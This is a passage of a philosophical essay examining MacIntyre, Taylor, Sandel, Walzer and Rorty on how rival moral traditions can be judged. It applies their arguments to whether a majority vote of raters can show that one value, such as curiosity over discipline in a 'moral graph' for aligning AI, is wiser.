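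This case is also easier than most, because the two traditions met in one university and one language, and Aquinas joined them instead of making either side give up. MacIntyre attempted something harder. According to New Oxford Review's *Alasdair MacIntyre*, he set out to defend Aquinas's own tradition against the Enlightenment and the followers of Nietzsche, whose premises are much further from Aquinas's.

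### What a judge has to learn

Aquinas could do this because he knew both traditions from the inside. MacIntyre expects the same of anyone who compares two traditions. In a passage quoted in Mars Hill Audio's *How the Enlightenment blinded us*, he writes that understanding another tradition means trying to give "the kind of account which an adherent would give".

He compares this to learning a "second first language". A child learns a first language by living among people who speak it, without translating from another. An adult can learn another language in much the same way, by joining in what its speakers do until there is no need to translate. MacIntyre thinks that only someone who has done this can tell what can be said in one language but not yet in the other. Someone who has only a phrasebook will tend to assume that whatever they can't translate is confused or unimportant.

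MacIntyre's best example, from his 1985 essay *Relativism, Power and Philosophy*, is a city in the north of Ireland. Corfield discusses the essay at length. The subject was close to MacIntyre. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his family had distant ties to Donegal, he learned Scots Gaelic from an aunt, and he described his early life as divided between a Gaelic culture of stories and a modern culture of theories.

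In 1700, Irish speakers called the city Doire Colmcille, St Columba's oak grove. Anyone who used that name was speaking of a place that had kept its identity since the saint's time, in 546. English settlers called it Londonderry, the name of a settlement founded in the seventeenth century, and anyone who used that name took for granted that the settlement was legitimate. The settlers thought they had acquired land that belonged to nobody, while the Irish thought the settlers had seized land that nobody could own. A person who spoke both languages well would have understood both sides but had no neutral name for the city.

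A speaker of modern English can say that the Irish called it one thing and the English another. MacIntyre thinks this is easy because modern languages carry few shared beliefs. He thinks the same lack of shared beliefs leaves us able to report both claims but unable to settle which was right. Corfield offers a parallel from mathematics, in which a Chinese mathematician in 1600 who knows the classic *Nine Chapters* learns Euclid's geometry from Jesuit missionaries. Today we could rewrite both in the language of set theory and check every step. We would then know which results are correct, but not which were worth proving.

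The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of an untranslatable way of thinking makes little sense, and John Haldane later turned this argument against MacIntyre. MacIntyre explains in English what "Doire Colmcille" implies, so apparently English speakers can understand it. If nobody could explain it, we would have no reason to think it meant anything. MacIntyre replied that each language has its own standards for a good translation, so an explanation that satisfies an English reader may seem to an Irish speaker to leave out the point. He also thought that gifted people can extend a language until it can express what it once couldn't, as Aquinas did for the language of the theologians.

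This reply preserves a more modest version of his view. People may later be able to translate what they can't translate now, so a judge's job is long and difficult but not impossible.

Defeating a rival tradition looks hardest when the two have grown up far apart. In a 1991 essay on Confucians and Aristotelians, MacIntyre grants that they agree about some of the virtues. But he thinks, as Sim (2009) explains in *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle*, that each system has its own standards for interpreting and explaining what people do, and that the two are ultimately incommensurable. When a boy bows to his grandfather, an Aristotelian may see good manners, while a Confucian may see ritual, a practice through which the boy becomes humane. Aristotle gives ritual no comparable place, and he explains the virtues through the life of the Greek city, which Confucius did not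 know. Slingerland, in *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, recognizes that MacIntyre's doubts are a problem for scholars who simply list Confucius's virtues and compare them with Aristotle's.

MacIntyre asks each side to learn the other's history well enough to see where the other side has failed by its own standards, and to look at its own history from the other's point of view. Either side might then discover that it has lost. Neither can know the outcome in advance, and the work could take generations.

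### What a vote can and can't establish

On this account, one tradition can defeat another even if nobody admits it. People hold on to failed views for many reasons, including pride and the interests of the institutions that teach them. A majority can also reject the better view. Aquinas's synthesis, for example, soon met resistance. In 1277, three years after Aquinas died, church authorities in Paris and Oxford condemned a range of Aristotelian teachings, including some of his. Lutz describes how Franciscan critics such as John Duns Scotus, who thought that the will determines itself, then set the questions for later generations. Pope Leo XIII called for a revival of Aquinas's thought only in 1879.

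Theologians voting in 1300 might well have sided against Aquinas, and Catholic theologians voting in 1900 would probably have sided with him. Neither vote would show whether he had solved the problems. MacIntyre thinks the tradition declined after Aquinas, although its leading thinkers saw the changes as improvements. A follower of Scotus would say the tradition did improve, and we would have to go back to the arguments to decide who was right.

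The same goes for the trial's vote on curiosity and discipline. To defeat discipline, curiosity would have to solve a problem that people who value discipline already recognise. The narrator of the transition story felt exhausted and uninspired by routine, but a parent who expects learning to be tiring won't see that as a failure of discipline. If children who had been drilled at nine gave up studying at nineteen, as soon as nobody made them do it, discipline would have failed by the parent's own standards. An account of curiosity that explained this failure would give the parent a reason to change.

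MacIntyre also used stories about people who came to judge differently, but he chose real lives and told them at length. One is about Vasily Grossman, a compliant Soviet writer who became a courageous witness against Soviet tyranny. Lutz says that these narratives are hard to summarize because they depend so heavily on the details of each person's circumstances and how their reasoning developed. A short invented story leaves out most of what a judge would need, and a rater may fill the gaps with assumptions from their own upbringing.

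Few raters will have what MacIntyre calls a second first language, meaning that they know another tradition as natively as their own, though a study could seek out people who do. One vote from someone who has lived in both traditions may be better evidence than many from people who know only one, so counting all votes equally is a poor way to find out whether one side has met MacIntyre's conditions.

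Even a unanimous vote by people who knew both traditions well would identify only the best account so far. Klingefjord and colleagues can accept this, since they claim no final justification for the values in their graph. But developers therefore have a reason to reopen old votes, especially when someone raises a problem the earlier raters had not considered.

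## Taylor's account of moral change as the correction of error

In MacIntyre's examples, a tradition usually loses because its own members can see that something has gone wrong. But people also change their values without such a crisis, and often believe they have learned something from the change. Taylor extended MacIntyre's idea to these cases in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989).

Taylor argues against the view that reason can't settle moral differences and each of us must go with the values that feel best, which he says most beginners in philosophy profess. Disputes like the one over abortion seem to support this view, because neither side can persuade the other. Taylor thinks people give up on moral reasoning because they expect it to work like a proof.

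### Wanting something and thinking it worth wanting

If Taylor wants a strawberry ice cream after lunch and then stops wanting it, he no longer has a reason to get it. But if someone stopped caring about cruelty, the rest of us would think them brutish. In what Taylor calls strong evaluation, people judge some goals to be worthy whether or not they happen to want them, and they judge their own wants by the same standard.

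Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, traces Taylor's idea of strong evaluation to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out that people have desires about their desires. For example, someone eating an ice cream on a beach while a child is drowning wants to be the kind of person who would drop the ice cream and help. Choosing between vanilla and strawberry is only weak evaluation, because neither flavour is nobler than the other.

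*Content and Context in the Philosophy of Charles Taylor* (Desouza, 1998) reprints an e-mail in which Taylor gives a less flattering example. He imagines that a colleague down the hall wins the Nobel Prize, and that he wants to burst into tears and smash the furniture but despises himself for wanting to. If someone offered to end his shame by making him happy to be jealous, he would refuse, because he doesn't want to be that kind of person.

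Another man might be proud of the same rage and think it manly, and he would be evaluating strongly too. The philosopher Owen Flanagan objected that this definition is so broad that it covers even someone who is convinced their fashion or social class is superior. Meijer accepts that such a person counts, provided they take the standard to be more than their own choice. Strong evaluation therefore describes how people hold their values, not whether those values are right. A parent who prizes discipline and one who prizes curiosity may both be evaluating strongly.

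Taylor came to regret the word "evaluation", because it suggests that people create values by evaluating. He thinks they are responding to something they can get right or wrong. His account of moral change depends on this, since people can correct an error only if there is something to be mistaken about.

### Starting from what the other person accepts

Taylor asks whether anyone could show a Nazi that he is wrong. One way would be to refute him with facts or principles that he has to accept whatever else he believes. Taylor calls this the apodeictic model, meaning that it aims at proof. The attempt would fail if the Nazi really saw nothing wrong with killing people.

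But Taylor doubts that we ever meet such a person. The Nazis didn't openly reject the ban on murder. They said their victims were not really human, or had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to everyone else. They needed these excuses because they accepted some version of the ban, and an opponent can attack the excuses. A committed Nazi probably won't listen, but an opponent can fail to persuade him and still show that he is wrong.

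Taylor calls this second way of arguing ad hominem. He means that it is addressed to a particular person and starts from what that person already accepts, or can't reject once they think clearly. He isn't using the phrase in its usual sense of attacking a person instead of their argument. If the reasoning succeeds, the person also understands themselves better.

Taylor finds an early attempt at this in John Stuart Mill, who said that nobody can prove an ultimate end but tried to show that people already desire happiness. G. E. Moore objected that people may desire something that isn't worth desiring. Taylor agrees that Mill's argument fails as it stands, since a smoker's inability to stop wanting cigarettes doesn't show that people ought to smoke. To make the argument work, Mill needed to show that people can't make sense of their own judgments of worth without valuing happiness, but his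 theory had no place for such judgments.

An obvious weakness of ad hominem reasoning is that two people can share a false belief. Most slaveholders could have argued with one another from premises they all accepted without ever questioning slavery. Taylor's best reply is that we have no more reliable guide than the account of our lives that makes most sense after careful thought. Natural science can't overrule that account, because science describes the world but doesn't show what is worth doing. Taylor seems right about the evidence people have, but careful people may still miss their shared mistakes.

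### Arguing without criteria

When Taylor discusses moral disputes with students, someone soon asks for "criteria". He defines these as considerations that meet two conditions. People who hold either view, clearly and without reservation, must accept them, and they must be enough to show which view is right. (The word has a different sense in the moral graph paper's definition of values.)

In the dispute over abortion, nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but this doesn't settle whether abortion is murder. The claim that a foetus is a person would do more to settle the question, but one side denies that claim. Taylor's students conclude that in any serious moral dispute, somebody will reject any consideration strong enough to decide the matter.

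Taylor answers that people can often do without criteria. In a later passage that Desouza quotes, Taylor adds that no decisive consideration could exist outside the perspectives in dispute. Someone who set aside everything that moves them morally would no longer understand a moral argument. He agrees with MacIntyre that there is no independent standard.

Taylor proposes that we compare two views by looking at the step from one to the other. A transition argument tries to show that this step is a gain in understanding, and that nobody can tell an equally plausible story in which the reverse step is a gain. Taylor calls this relation asymmetric. People who ask for criteria imagine instead that we judge each view separately and then compare the results, as we compare the scores of two football teams.

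A transition argument establishes less than a proof does. A physicist who proves that gravity weakens with the square of the distance shows that every other formula is wrong. A transition argument shows only that one view is less false than another. It is addressed to people who hold the worse view, so people who hold a third view may have no reason to change.

### Galileo and the cannonball

Aristotle's followers held that nothing moves without a mover. This works well for a cart, but a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. They knew this was a problem, and philosophers in Padua and elsewhere looked for something that might keep pushing the ball, but never found it.

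Galileo and his successors held that a body in motion keeps moving unless something interferes, so there is no need to explain why the cannonball keeps going. (Galileo himself thought that this natural motion was circular.) Physicists can then explain the cannonball's motion, and also why the philosophers in Padua failed in their search, since they were looking for a cause that does not exist.

In this first form of transition argument, people who adopt the new view can make sense of the old view's difficulties better than its defenders could. Taylor thinks this mattered a great deal at the time, when the new physics had fewer successes. The step makes sense in only one direction, because someone going back to Aristotle could not explain Galileo's work as a similar series of failures.

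This form is close to MacIntyre's conditions for ending an epistemological crisis, and Taylor takes the example from him. It is also fairly close to the ordinary idea of criteria, since both sides agreed that the cannonball was a problem.

### When the old view can't explain the new one's success

The change in physics was part of a larger change in what it meant to understand nature. Taylor argues that before the seventeenth century, people who studied nature hoped to understand it as a meaningful order, somewhat as we understand a work of art. Knowing this order also meant knowing one's place in it and how to live. Modern scientists understand nature more as a mechanic understands an engine, by knowing how it works and what they can do with it.

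A modern scientist might point to steam engines and vaccines as proof that the new science is better. A philosopher of the old school could reply that understanding was meant to help people live in harmony with the world, not to produce machines, and modern societies are not obviously good at that. Each side succeeds by its own standard, so the choice between them looks like a matter of taste.

Taylor thinks we can choose between the older science and the newer one if we ask each side to explain the other. The older thinkers knew that people could discover useful tricks, but they expected such discoveries to stay small and scattered, because they thought material things embodied their forms too imperfectly to follow exact, universal laws. Their assumptions therefore could not explain how scientists later found such laws and people used them to do things nobody had thought possible. If the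 gods on Olympus had compared the two sciences before either had any results, they would have had no way to choose, but the results gave them one.

The old school couldn't dismiss these results, because everyone has to find their way around and get things done, and everyone recognises that getting better at it takes some kind of knowledge. Taylor calls this a human constant. His second form of argument starts from something both sides recognise but one side has treated as minor. Supporters of the new view develop it so far that the old view can no longer explain it or treat it as minor.

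Taylor's account goes further than MacIntyre's in one respect. The older science had not failed by its own standards, but its defenders still had a reason to change their minds. Taylor's account can therefore apply to people whose tradition has standards too low for it to fall into crisis.

The argument shows that the older thinkers were wrong about how much practical knowledge people could gain, but it leaves open whether anything was lost when people stopped looking for a meaningful order. In the largely admiring *Morality, Identity, and Historical Explanation* (1991), Calhoun notes that Taylor says much less about loss than about gain, although most of the changes he describes probably involved both.

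### Cruel punishment

Taylor's moral example of the second form is public torture. Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* opens with the extraordinarily cruel execution, in front of a crowd, of a man condemned as a parricide in eighteenth-century France. Few parents today would take their children to such an execution, at least not without some shame.

Taylor thinks that people in the eighteenth century cared about pain but thought other things mattered more. They believed that a terrible crime damaged an order that included both society and the cosmos, and that the punishment had to undo the damage. The worse the crime, the more horrible the punishment needed to be. When people stopped believing in this order, they lost their reason for overriding the concern about suffering that they had always had.

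As with science, something people had long recognised became more important when they gave up the beliefs that had limited it. Anyone who went back to the old punishments would also have to bring back the old picture of the cosmos, which Taylor thinks science has given us good reason to reject.

This case is weaker than Galileo's. People can believe that justice demands retribution without believing in a cosmic order. Kant accepted Newton's physics and still held that murderers must die. But he also thought they should be executed without mistreatment, which fits Taylor's view rather well. Taylor claims only that the decline of belief in a cosmic order is one rational ground for our aversion to cruelty. He says there were other causes, some of them perhaps sinister, and he admits that human constants are harder to establish in morals than in science.

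### Joe and Pete

In both of these forms, we judge the step by comparing the view it starts from with the view it leads to. In the third, we trust the new view because we can see that the step itself was good.

Taylor imagines walking into a classroom and seeming to see a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. He rubs his eyes, looks carefully, and sees that it really is there. His first thought, that there might or might not be an elephant, was much less likely to be wrong. He trusts the second look anyway, because he knows that rubbing his eyes and paying attention make him see better.

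Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and has been half-consciously assuming that people don't resent those they love. Once he sees that the two feelings can go together, he is sure that he loves her. He trusts his new view of himself because he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

Pete screams at his parents, is arrogant with his younger siblings, and always feels cheated. He comes to see that he had assumed the family owed him more because he was the eldest. He would never have agreed to such a principle if someone had put it to him, and now that he recognises it, he rejects it. He thinks he has grown morally, because his old view depended on a belief he could hold only while he didn't see it clearly.

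All three stories are about one person changing their mind, but a friend could also suggest to Joe that he is confused, and a social worker could do the same for Pete. If Joe and Pete accept the description, they have already made the change. Taylor thinks this is the most common kind of practical reasoning. We point out a contradiction in someone's beliefs, a confusion, or something important to them that they have been ignoring, and we don't need criteria to do it.

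Joe's case is convincing in almost any tradition, since people everywhere sometimes resent those they love. Pete's case is harder. Suppose he had grown up in a family where the eldest son has special duties and his siblings owe him deference. He might have answered the social worker, "Yes, that is what they owe me." Stating the belief openly would not have removed any confusion. The social worker could insist that he was still confused, but she would be relying on her own ideas about families. The third form works for Pete because his other convictions already condemn the belief he discovers.

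People also tell stories of corrected error in both directions. A woman leaves a strict church and says that she had mistaken fear for faith, while her brother joins it and says that he had mistaken drifting for freedom. Each may be right about their own life, but if both stories are equally good, neither shows that it is wiser in general to leave or to join. To claim that one direction is wiser, we would have to tell the reverse story as well as we can and find that it fails.

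Taylor seems to accept this. In a passage from *Sources of the Self* (1989) that Calhoun quotes, he says that the most reliable moral view rests on our strongest intuitions after they have survived proposals to move away from them. So a person can't rely only on the feeling that a change was a gain, but also has to consider seriously what someone who went the other way would tell them.

### From MacIntyre to the moral graph

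In his notes, Taylor credits MacIntyre's 1977 essay on epistemological crises. MacIntyre argued that we can explain why one scientific theory is better than another only if we can tell an intelligible and historically true story in which the theories are successive episodes. Taylor took from this the idea that we can settle some disputes by describing a transition as a gain or a loss. He also quotes MacIntyre's remark about the best account so far.

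The two philosophers continued to share this standard. MacIntyre (2018), in *Charles Taylor and dramatic narrative*, applied it to Taylor's own histories of the modern self and of secularisation. He complained that critics objected to individual arguments or historical claims. He wrote that an adequate reply would need a rival narrative that accounted for everything in Taylor's and more, and explained where Taylor's went wrong.

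Taylor reprinted his paper in *Philosophical Arguments* in 1995. Klingefjord and colleagues cite a work of his from that year to support their claim that moral learning can be justified locally. They also use his term "epistemic gain", meaning a change of view that improves understanding, for cases where one value corrects an error or omission in another. They add that many people would think someone who made this change had learned something, which may or may not still be Taylor's idea.

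Taylor's third form made the idea much easier to adapt for a vote. MacIntyre's judge may need years to learn a second tradition, but Joe could clear up his confusion in one conversation with a friend. A language model can write a story about someone like Joe in a paragraph, but it couldn't fit the meeting of Augustine and Aristotle in Paris into the same space.

### Aztec sacrifice and Berber honour

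Taylor accepts that transition arguments can't settle every dispute. If two people really share no relevant commitment, he says, reason can't resolve their disagreement, and this is most likely when they come from very different cultures.

Taylor's hardest case is human sacrifice among the Aztecs. Cortés thought they worshipped the devil. Taylor says that we understand the place of sacrifice in their lives hardly any better, and that only our commitment to "a sophisticated pluralism" keeps us from a similar verdict. He thinks this case gives relativism some support. But he thinks nobody can know in advance which disputes are hopeless, so people have to try to resolve them.

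Taylor suggests two ways to try to correct moral error. One is to develop an insight that is present in some form everywhere, such as the special importance of human beings, until it is hard to deny. The other is to challenge the beliefs about the world that keep people from acting on that insight. For example, someone may agree that women are human beings and deserve the same standing as men, but claim that nature has unfortunately made them less able, and people can test that claim.

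Taylor then considers a group of Berber tribesmen. On one account, they consider women's chastity so central to family honour that a man may be obliged to kill a kinswoman who has lost hers. It would be useless to read them Mill. If they treat honour as the highest good and regard every foreign idea of it as depravity, Taylor thinks no argument can persuade them.

People who value honour may also believe that it has to fit with other things, such as the demands of God or success in war. If they take other peoples' ideas of honour seriously, one of them might wonder whether another people's idea is better because it fits those things better. They could then argue about what true honour is without giving up honour itself.

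Taylor thinks a lot depends on people being able to see their own society as one among many, but some arguments can start earlier than he suggests. A Berber who had never thought about other societies could still ask whether God permits the killing. He would need only two commitments of his own that seemed to conflict.

### Is it a gain to see one's culture as one among many?

Taylor says there is "no doubt" that coming to see one's own culture in this way is an epistemic gain. People may be less happy afterwards, and may lose something valuable that depended on taking their way of life for granted. He still thinks they were blind before and now understand the human condition better.

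Part of Taylor's claim is true. There are many cultures in which people live recognisably human lives, and someone who can't imagine this is missing a fact, whatever tradition they belong to. The asymmetry also seems clear, because a traveller who comes home can explain why her village's way of life once seemed to her the only possible one, but nobody could discover that there are no other ways to live.

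The idea is older than modern liberalism. In the fifth century BC, Herodotus told how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. Darius then asked some Indians, who did eat theirs, what it would take to make them burn the bodies. Both groups were horrified, and Herodotus concluded that every people thinks its own customs best.

The case against Taylor is that he claims more than the fact that there are many cultures. He says that a person with a truer grasp of the human condition can understand some other cultures sympathetically, and realises that they ought ideally to understand more. Cortés had seen the Aztecs' cities and knew that they lived differently, yet he concluded that their religion was devilish. He lacked sympathy, and the belief that sympathy leads to better understanding.

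A devout person today might accept every fact about other religions and still refuse to regard her own as one possibility among many, because she thinks God revealed it. She could add that such comparisons weaken some goods. A husband could have married someone else, for example, but thinking about that every day wouldn't necessarily make him wiser. Taylor can answer that she would be losing something other than knowledge. But then a change can be an epistemic gain and still leave a person less wise about how to live.

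Calhoun points out that many people hesitate to condemn another culture's practices because they think it disrespectful, but that universal respect is itself a demanding modern moral ideal. People who refuse to judge for this reason are therefore also relying on a particular moral view. This helps Taylor against the relativist, but it makes it harder for him to present his own pluralism as a view anyone would accept once they knew the facts.

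Taylor is probably right that members of almost any tradition can accept that other ways of life exist and that it is a mistake not to know this, but too confident that they should approach those ways of life with sympathy. Each tradition has to settle that question for its own reasons. Many have reasons to be sympathetic. A Thomist, for example, might study pagans carefully because Aquinas learned so much from one. But that would make sympathy a standard those traditions share, not one that is independent of them.

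When Desouza asked Taylor in 1998 how much of his account was Western and how much was universal, Taylor granted that perhaps all his examples were specific to a culture, but said he was looking for what was universal in them. He also said that everyone's culture inevitably narrows them. He thought the only way to offset some of the damage was to become "multilingual or multicultural".

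## Sandel, Walzer and Rorty on judging from within a community

Taylor hoped people could offset the narrowness of their own culture by learning another. The American philosophers Michael Sandel, Michael Walzer and Richard Rorty worry less about that narrowness. They share MacIntyre's doubt that anyone can judge from outside all communities, but each thinks people can judge well enough from inside one.

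Critics usually call Sandel, Walzer, MacIntyre and Taylor "communitarians", though none of the four chose the label. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Communitarianism*, Walzer and Taylor call themselves liberals, Sandel prefers "republican", and MacIntyre denied ever being a communitarian.

### Sandel on the judge without attachments

One way to look for a neutral judge is to ask, as Rawls did in 1971, what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents or religion. A Muslim who didn't know her religion, for example, couldn't favour Muslims.

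In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Sandel asks what sort of person could make this choice. He thinks Rawls assumes that people exist first and take on their loyalties afterwards. Such a person is a "free and independent self, unencumbered by prior moral ties", a phrase quoted in Commonweal's *Public Philosophy*. Some loyalties do work like this. Someone can leave a golf club and still be the same person. But Sandel writes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism*, that people also think of themselves "as members of this family or community or nation or people". They seldom chose to belong to these groups.

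A woman who looks after her ailing father doesn't usually think she chose to be his daughter. If she set aside her father, her faith and her other attachments of this kind to judge fairly whether duty or independence is wiser, she would no longer know why either value mattered. Sandel thinks a person with no such attachments would lack character and moral depth, so she would have no basis for judging.

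The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka replied that liberals don't need such a person. They need only hold that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination". For example, a wife must be free to ask whether her community is right about what makes a good wife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible answer to Kymlicka, which is that some attachments go too deep for anyone to give up without serious psychological harm. An Inuit person from Canada's far north can't suddenly decide to stop being Inuit.

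Kymlicka seems right that people can question most of their attachments one at a time. But the wife examines her idea of marriage using other convictions, perhaps about fairness or what God wants. She can examine those later, but she can't examine all her convictions at once and still have something to reason with. Kymlicka therefore shows that people can criticise their own upbringing, but not that they can judge from outside every upbringing.

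Dagger (1999), in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*, warns that Sandel risks undermining liberal principles he himself relies on. If membership in a community makes people who they are, the community might tell them they have no right to judge it.

Sandel rejected that conclusion in the preface to the 1998 second edition of his book. He compared neo-Nazis who wanted to march in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived, with civil rights marchers in the segregated South. If local values settled the matter, both communities could keep the marchers out. Sandel thinks the cases differ because the neo-Nazis promoted hatred and the civil rights marchers sought equal rights. In his view, people have to judge whether a cause is good, and a community's approval doesn't show that it is. He says less about how people from different communities should do this when their convictions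 conflict.

### Walzer on shared meanings

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer argues that the fair way to distribute a good depends on what the good means to the people who share it. Medieval Christians in Europe thought the soul mattered most, so they paid compulsory tithes to provide everyone with a priest, and left medicine largely to those who could afford it. Many of their descendants think it unjust if a poor person can't see a doctor, but don't expect the state to supply a priest. For Walzer, each arrangement made sense given what people believed they needed, and neither is correct for all societies.

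Walzer (1985), in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, argues that people can criticise their own society by interpreting values it already holds. He compares morality to a house that one family has lived in for generations, with unplanned additions. He compares principles that strangers work out together to a hotel. Travellers may be glad of the rooms, and refugees may badly need them, but the travellers have no duty to live by the hotel's rules when they get home.

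Walzer's main example is Amos, who prophesied in Israel in the eighth century BC. Amos accuses the rich of lying down beside the altars on clothes "taken in pledge". The charge makes sense only to people who know a law in Exodus, which says that a lender who takes a poor man's cloak as security must return it by sunset, because the man has nothing else to sleep in. Amos also attacks merchants who keep the Sabbath but can hardly wait for it to end so they can go back to cheating the poor with false weights.

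Amos concluded that God cares more about justice than about feasts and sacrifices. The priest Amaziah could have found texts to support the sacrifices. Walzer admits that nothing could have ended such an argument for good, but he thinks Amos had the stronger case. The Israelites believed that God had freed them from slavery in Egypt, and Amos showed them that their own poor were now in the slaves' position. Amos ranked two values for people who held both, using a reason from their own history.

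The prophet Jonah has less to appeal to when God sends him to Nineveh, a foreign city whose laws and gods he doesn't know. His whole message is that the city will fall in forty days, yet the people understand that they have done wrong and give up their "violence". Walzer takes this as a sign of a minimal code, recognised in almost every society, that forbids murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty. Jonah could appeal to that code, but he couldn't have told the Ninevites whether keeping their festivals mattered more than treating their debtors well.

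### Whose meanings are they?

The main objection to Walzer is that the meanings a society shares may be the ones its most powerful members taught everyone else. His suggestion that the Indian caste system might be just by its own standards is especially open to this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many Indian thinkers see caste as an unfortunate legacy that Indians should work to overcome. It also reports Elizabeth Frazer's complaint that people have often used the word "community" to justify hierarchy. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 1989 that the problem with relying on shared meanings is worst where domination is most complete, because dissenting ideas have the least chance to develop there.

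Walzer replies with an argument from Karl Marx and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. Rulers have to claim that they serve everyone, not just themselves, and to make the claim convincing they have to include some of what the people below them want. The middle classes of revolutionary France, for instance, proclaimed equality, by which they meant equality before the law and careers open to talent. Workers could take it to mean more, and later critics used it against capitalism.

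The reply works well for equality, which sounds like a promise to everybody. It has less force when the official doctrine is that people are unequal by birth. Even there, Ravidas, a north Indian poet from a leatherworking caste, drew on the devotion to God that he shared with Brahmins to argue that caste doesn't matter to God. So Walzer is probably right that critics can nearly always begin from beliefs their community already holds. But persuading people may take centuries, and a vote taken in the meantime would still reflect what the powerful had taught.

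The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that people will never agree on which interpretation of their values is better unless they have a correct moral theory. Walzer answers that even with such a theory, they would disagree about what it means, as readers of Rawls do. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a theory to end the argument, but it doesn't tell a rater how to choose between two plausible interpretations.

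### Could thin morality rank two values cards?

In *Thick and Thin*, Walzer (1994) recalls seeing television pictures in 1989 of people marching through Prague with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He knew little about their culture, but he understood at once that they wanted their leaders to stop lying and the police to stop arresting people arbitrarily, and he could have marched with them. If the same people had then designed a health service, they would have argued from their own history, and he would have had no reason to expect the rest of the world to adopt their plan.

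Walzer calls the demands on the signs thin morality and the later arguments thick. He thinks people learn a thick morality first, and notice what it has in common with others mainly in a crisis. When they try to write the common part down, they have to use the language of some particular morality, because "there is no neutral (unexpressive) moral language". Thin morality is therefore closer to a shared standard than to an independent one.

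A rater who had only thin morality to go on would have no way to rank "Inspiring Discipline" against "Igniting Curiosity". Both would pass, since neither card recommends murder, lies or tyranny. Thin morality could exclude a third card with instructions for parents to starve a lazy child, but even this filter needs interpreting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who all reject cruel and unusual punishment but disagree about whether cutting off a thief's hand qualifies.

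To rank the two cards, a rater needs thicker beliefs about what childhood is for. The curiosity card's advice that parents look for chances to guide a child towards their passions makes most sense if the child will one day choose an occupation. Walzer says that the idea of a career open to talents might not even be comprehensible in a society where children inherit their parents' work and learn it at home. He sees no reason to think that people there are morally backward. A blacksmith whose son will take over the forge could admire the boy's interest in the stars and still think discipline is the wiser value.

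Walzer also does not think fair rules of discussion would provide the missing standard. According to Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, he denies that such rules are universal. He thinks they come from democratic cultures that already value equality and free speech, and are therefore part of a thick morality.

Walzer (1989), in *Nation and Universe*, finds another account of what all peoples have in common in the Book of Amos, where God asks the Israelites whether he didn't also bring the Philistines out of Caphtor and the Syrians out of Kir. Walzer takes this to mean that each people can have its own liberation and need not come under the same law afterwards. He calls this reiterative universalism, and contrasts it with the belief that one law covers everybody. The hope for a single model that the whole world finds wise is closer to the belief in one law. Under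 reiterative universalism, each people might draw its own moral graph, and the arrows could differ from one graph to another.

### Rorty on admitting that one is partial

Rorty goes further than Walzer. He thinks justifying a belief means satisfying an audience, which people can do only when the audience's standards overlap with their own. In *Solidarity or Objectivity?* (1985) he accepts the name "ethnocentrism" for this view. He says everyone divides humanity into those who share enough of their beliefs for a fruitful conversation and those who don't, and has to justify beliefs only to the first group.

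MacIntyre thinks that being one tradition among others damages liberalism. Rorty agrees that it is one, but thinks liberals should say so and carry on. They can defend a free press by comparing societies with and without one and explaining which they prefer and why. They will judge these societies by liberal standards, and Rorty doesn't think anyone has better ones to offer them.

In a 1983 essay, Rorty considers a child found wandering in the woods, the last survivor of a slaughtered nation. If human dignity depends on belonging to a community, she has none. Rorty accepts this, but denies that whoever finds her may treat her like an animal. He says that taking in such strangers is part of our tradition, a custom that atheists like him gratefully borrow from Jews and Christians.

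On Rorty's view, then, it is a matter of luck whether the people who find the child treat her well. Rorty could reply that a proof of her dignity wouldn't have stopped the men who killed her people, and he would probably be right. But most people who believe in her dignity also believe that those men were wrong whatever their own tradition taught. Rorty can say only that they were wrong by our standards, and he thinks no one can say more. Readers who find this too weak have a serious reason to reject his view.

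Critics also worry that ethnocentrism makes people smug. The philosopher Tracy Llanera replies that they should fear what she calls egotism, a kind of ethnocentrism that resists openness and social change. Her reply defends liberals who live up to Rorty's hope that they would keep enlarging the group they call "we". But a community that takes no pride in openness could use Rorty's argument to justify staying closed, and he could answer it only with reasons it doesn't accept.

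A further objection applies Rorty's test to his own philosophy. He denied that true beliefs work by representing the world accurately. Dzhokhadze (2020), in *Rorty's Socio-Ethnocentrism*, points out that most people don't share this attitude, so Rorty's view seems to lack the acceptance that he says justifies a belief. He could answer that he was trying to change people's minds. But then a minority view can be worth hearing before it has convinced anyone, and a vote would be a poor way to identify it.

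### What each would say a majority vote reports

Suppose that sixty of a hundred raters agree that the narrator who moved from discipline to curiosity became wiser.

Sandel would say that the vote shows what people with particular attachments think of a narrator who seems to have very few. The story mentions a friend, but no parents, children or faith. Raters might judge differently if the narrator had a family to feed. Even if all hundred raters agreed, Sandel would still ask whether curiosity deserved their approval.

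For Walzer, the vote shows that most of these raters currently find one interpretation of their values persuasive. He says the best interpretation may be a new one, not the sum of everyone's as found by "survey research". He retells a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Eliezer, outvoted on a point of law, appeals to heaven, and a voice from heaven says he is right. Rabbi Joshua answers that the law "is not in heaven", so the majority's decision stands. Walzer sides with Joshua about the procedure, but he calls the majority temporary and notes that we never learn from the story who was right about the law. If the hundred raters came from several societies, they would have no single set of shared values to interpret, so the result might depend mostly on which society had the most raters.

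Rorty would say the vote shows what most of this group can now justify to one another. He wouldn't think the vote had missed some further fact about which value is really wiser, though a larger or better-informed group might vote differently. A developer could follow the result without apology when advising people who share the group's standards. The developer would have to try to persuade anyone else, and might fail.

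## The case for standards that every tradition can share

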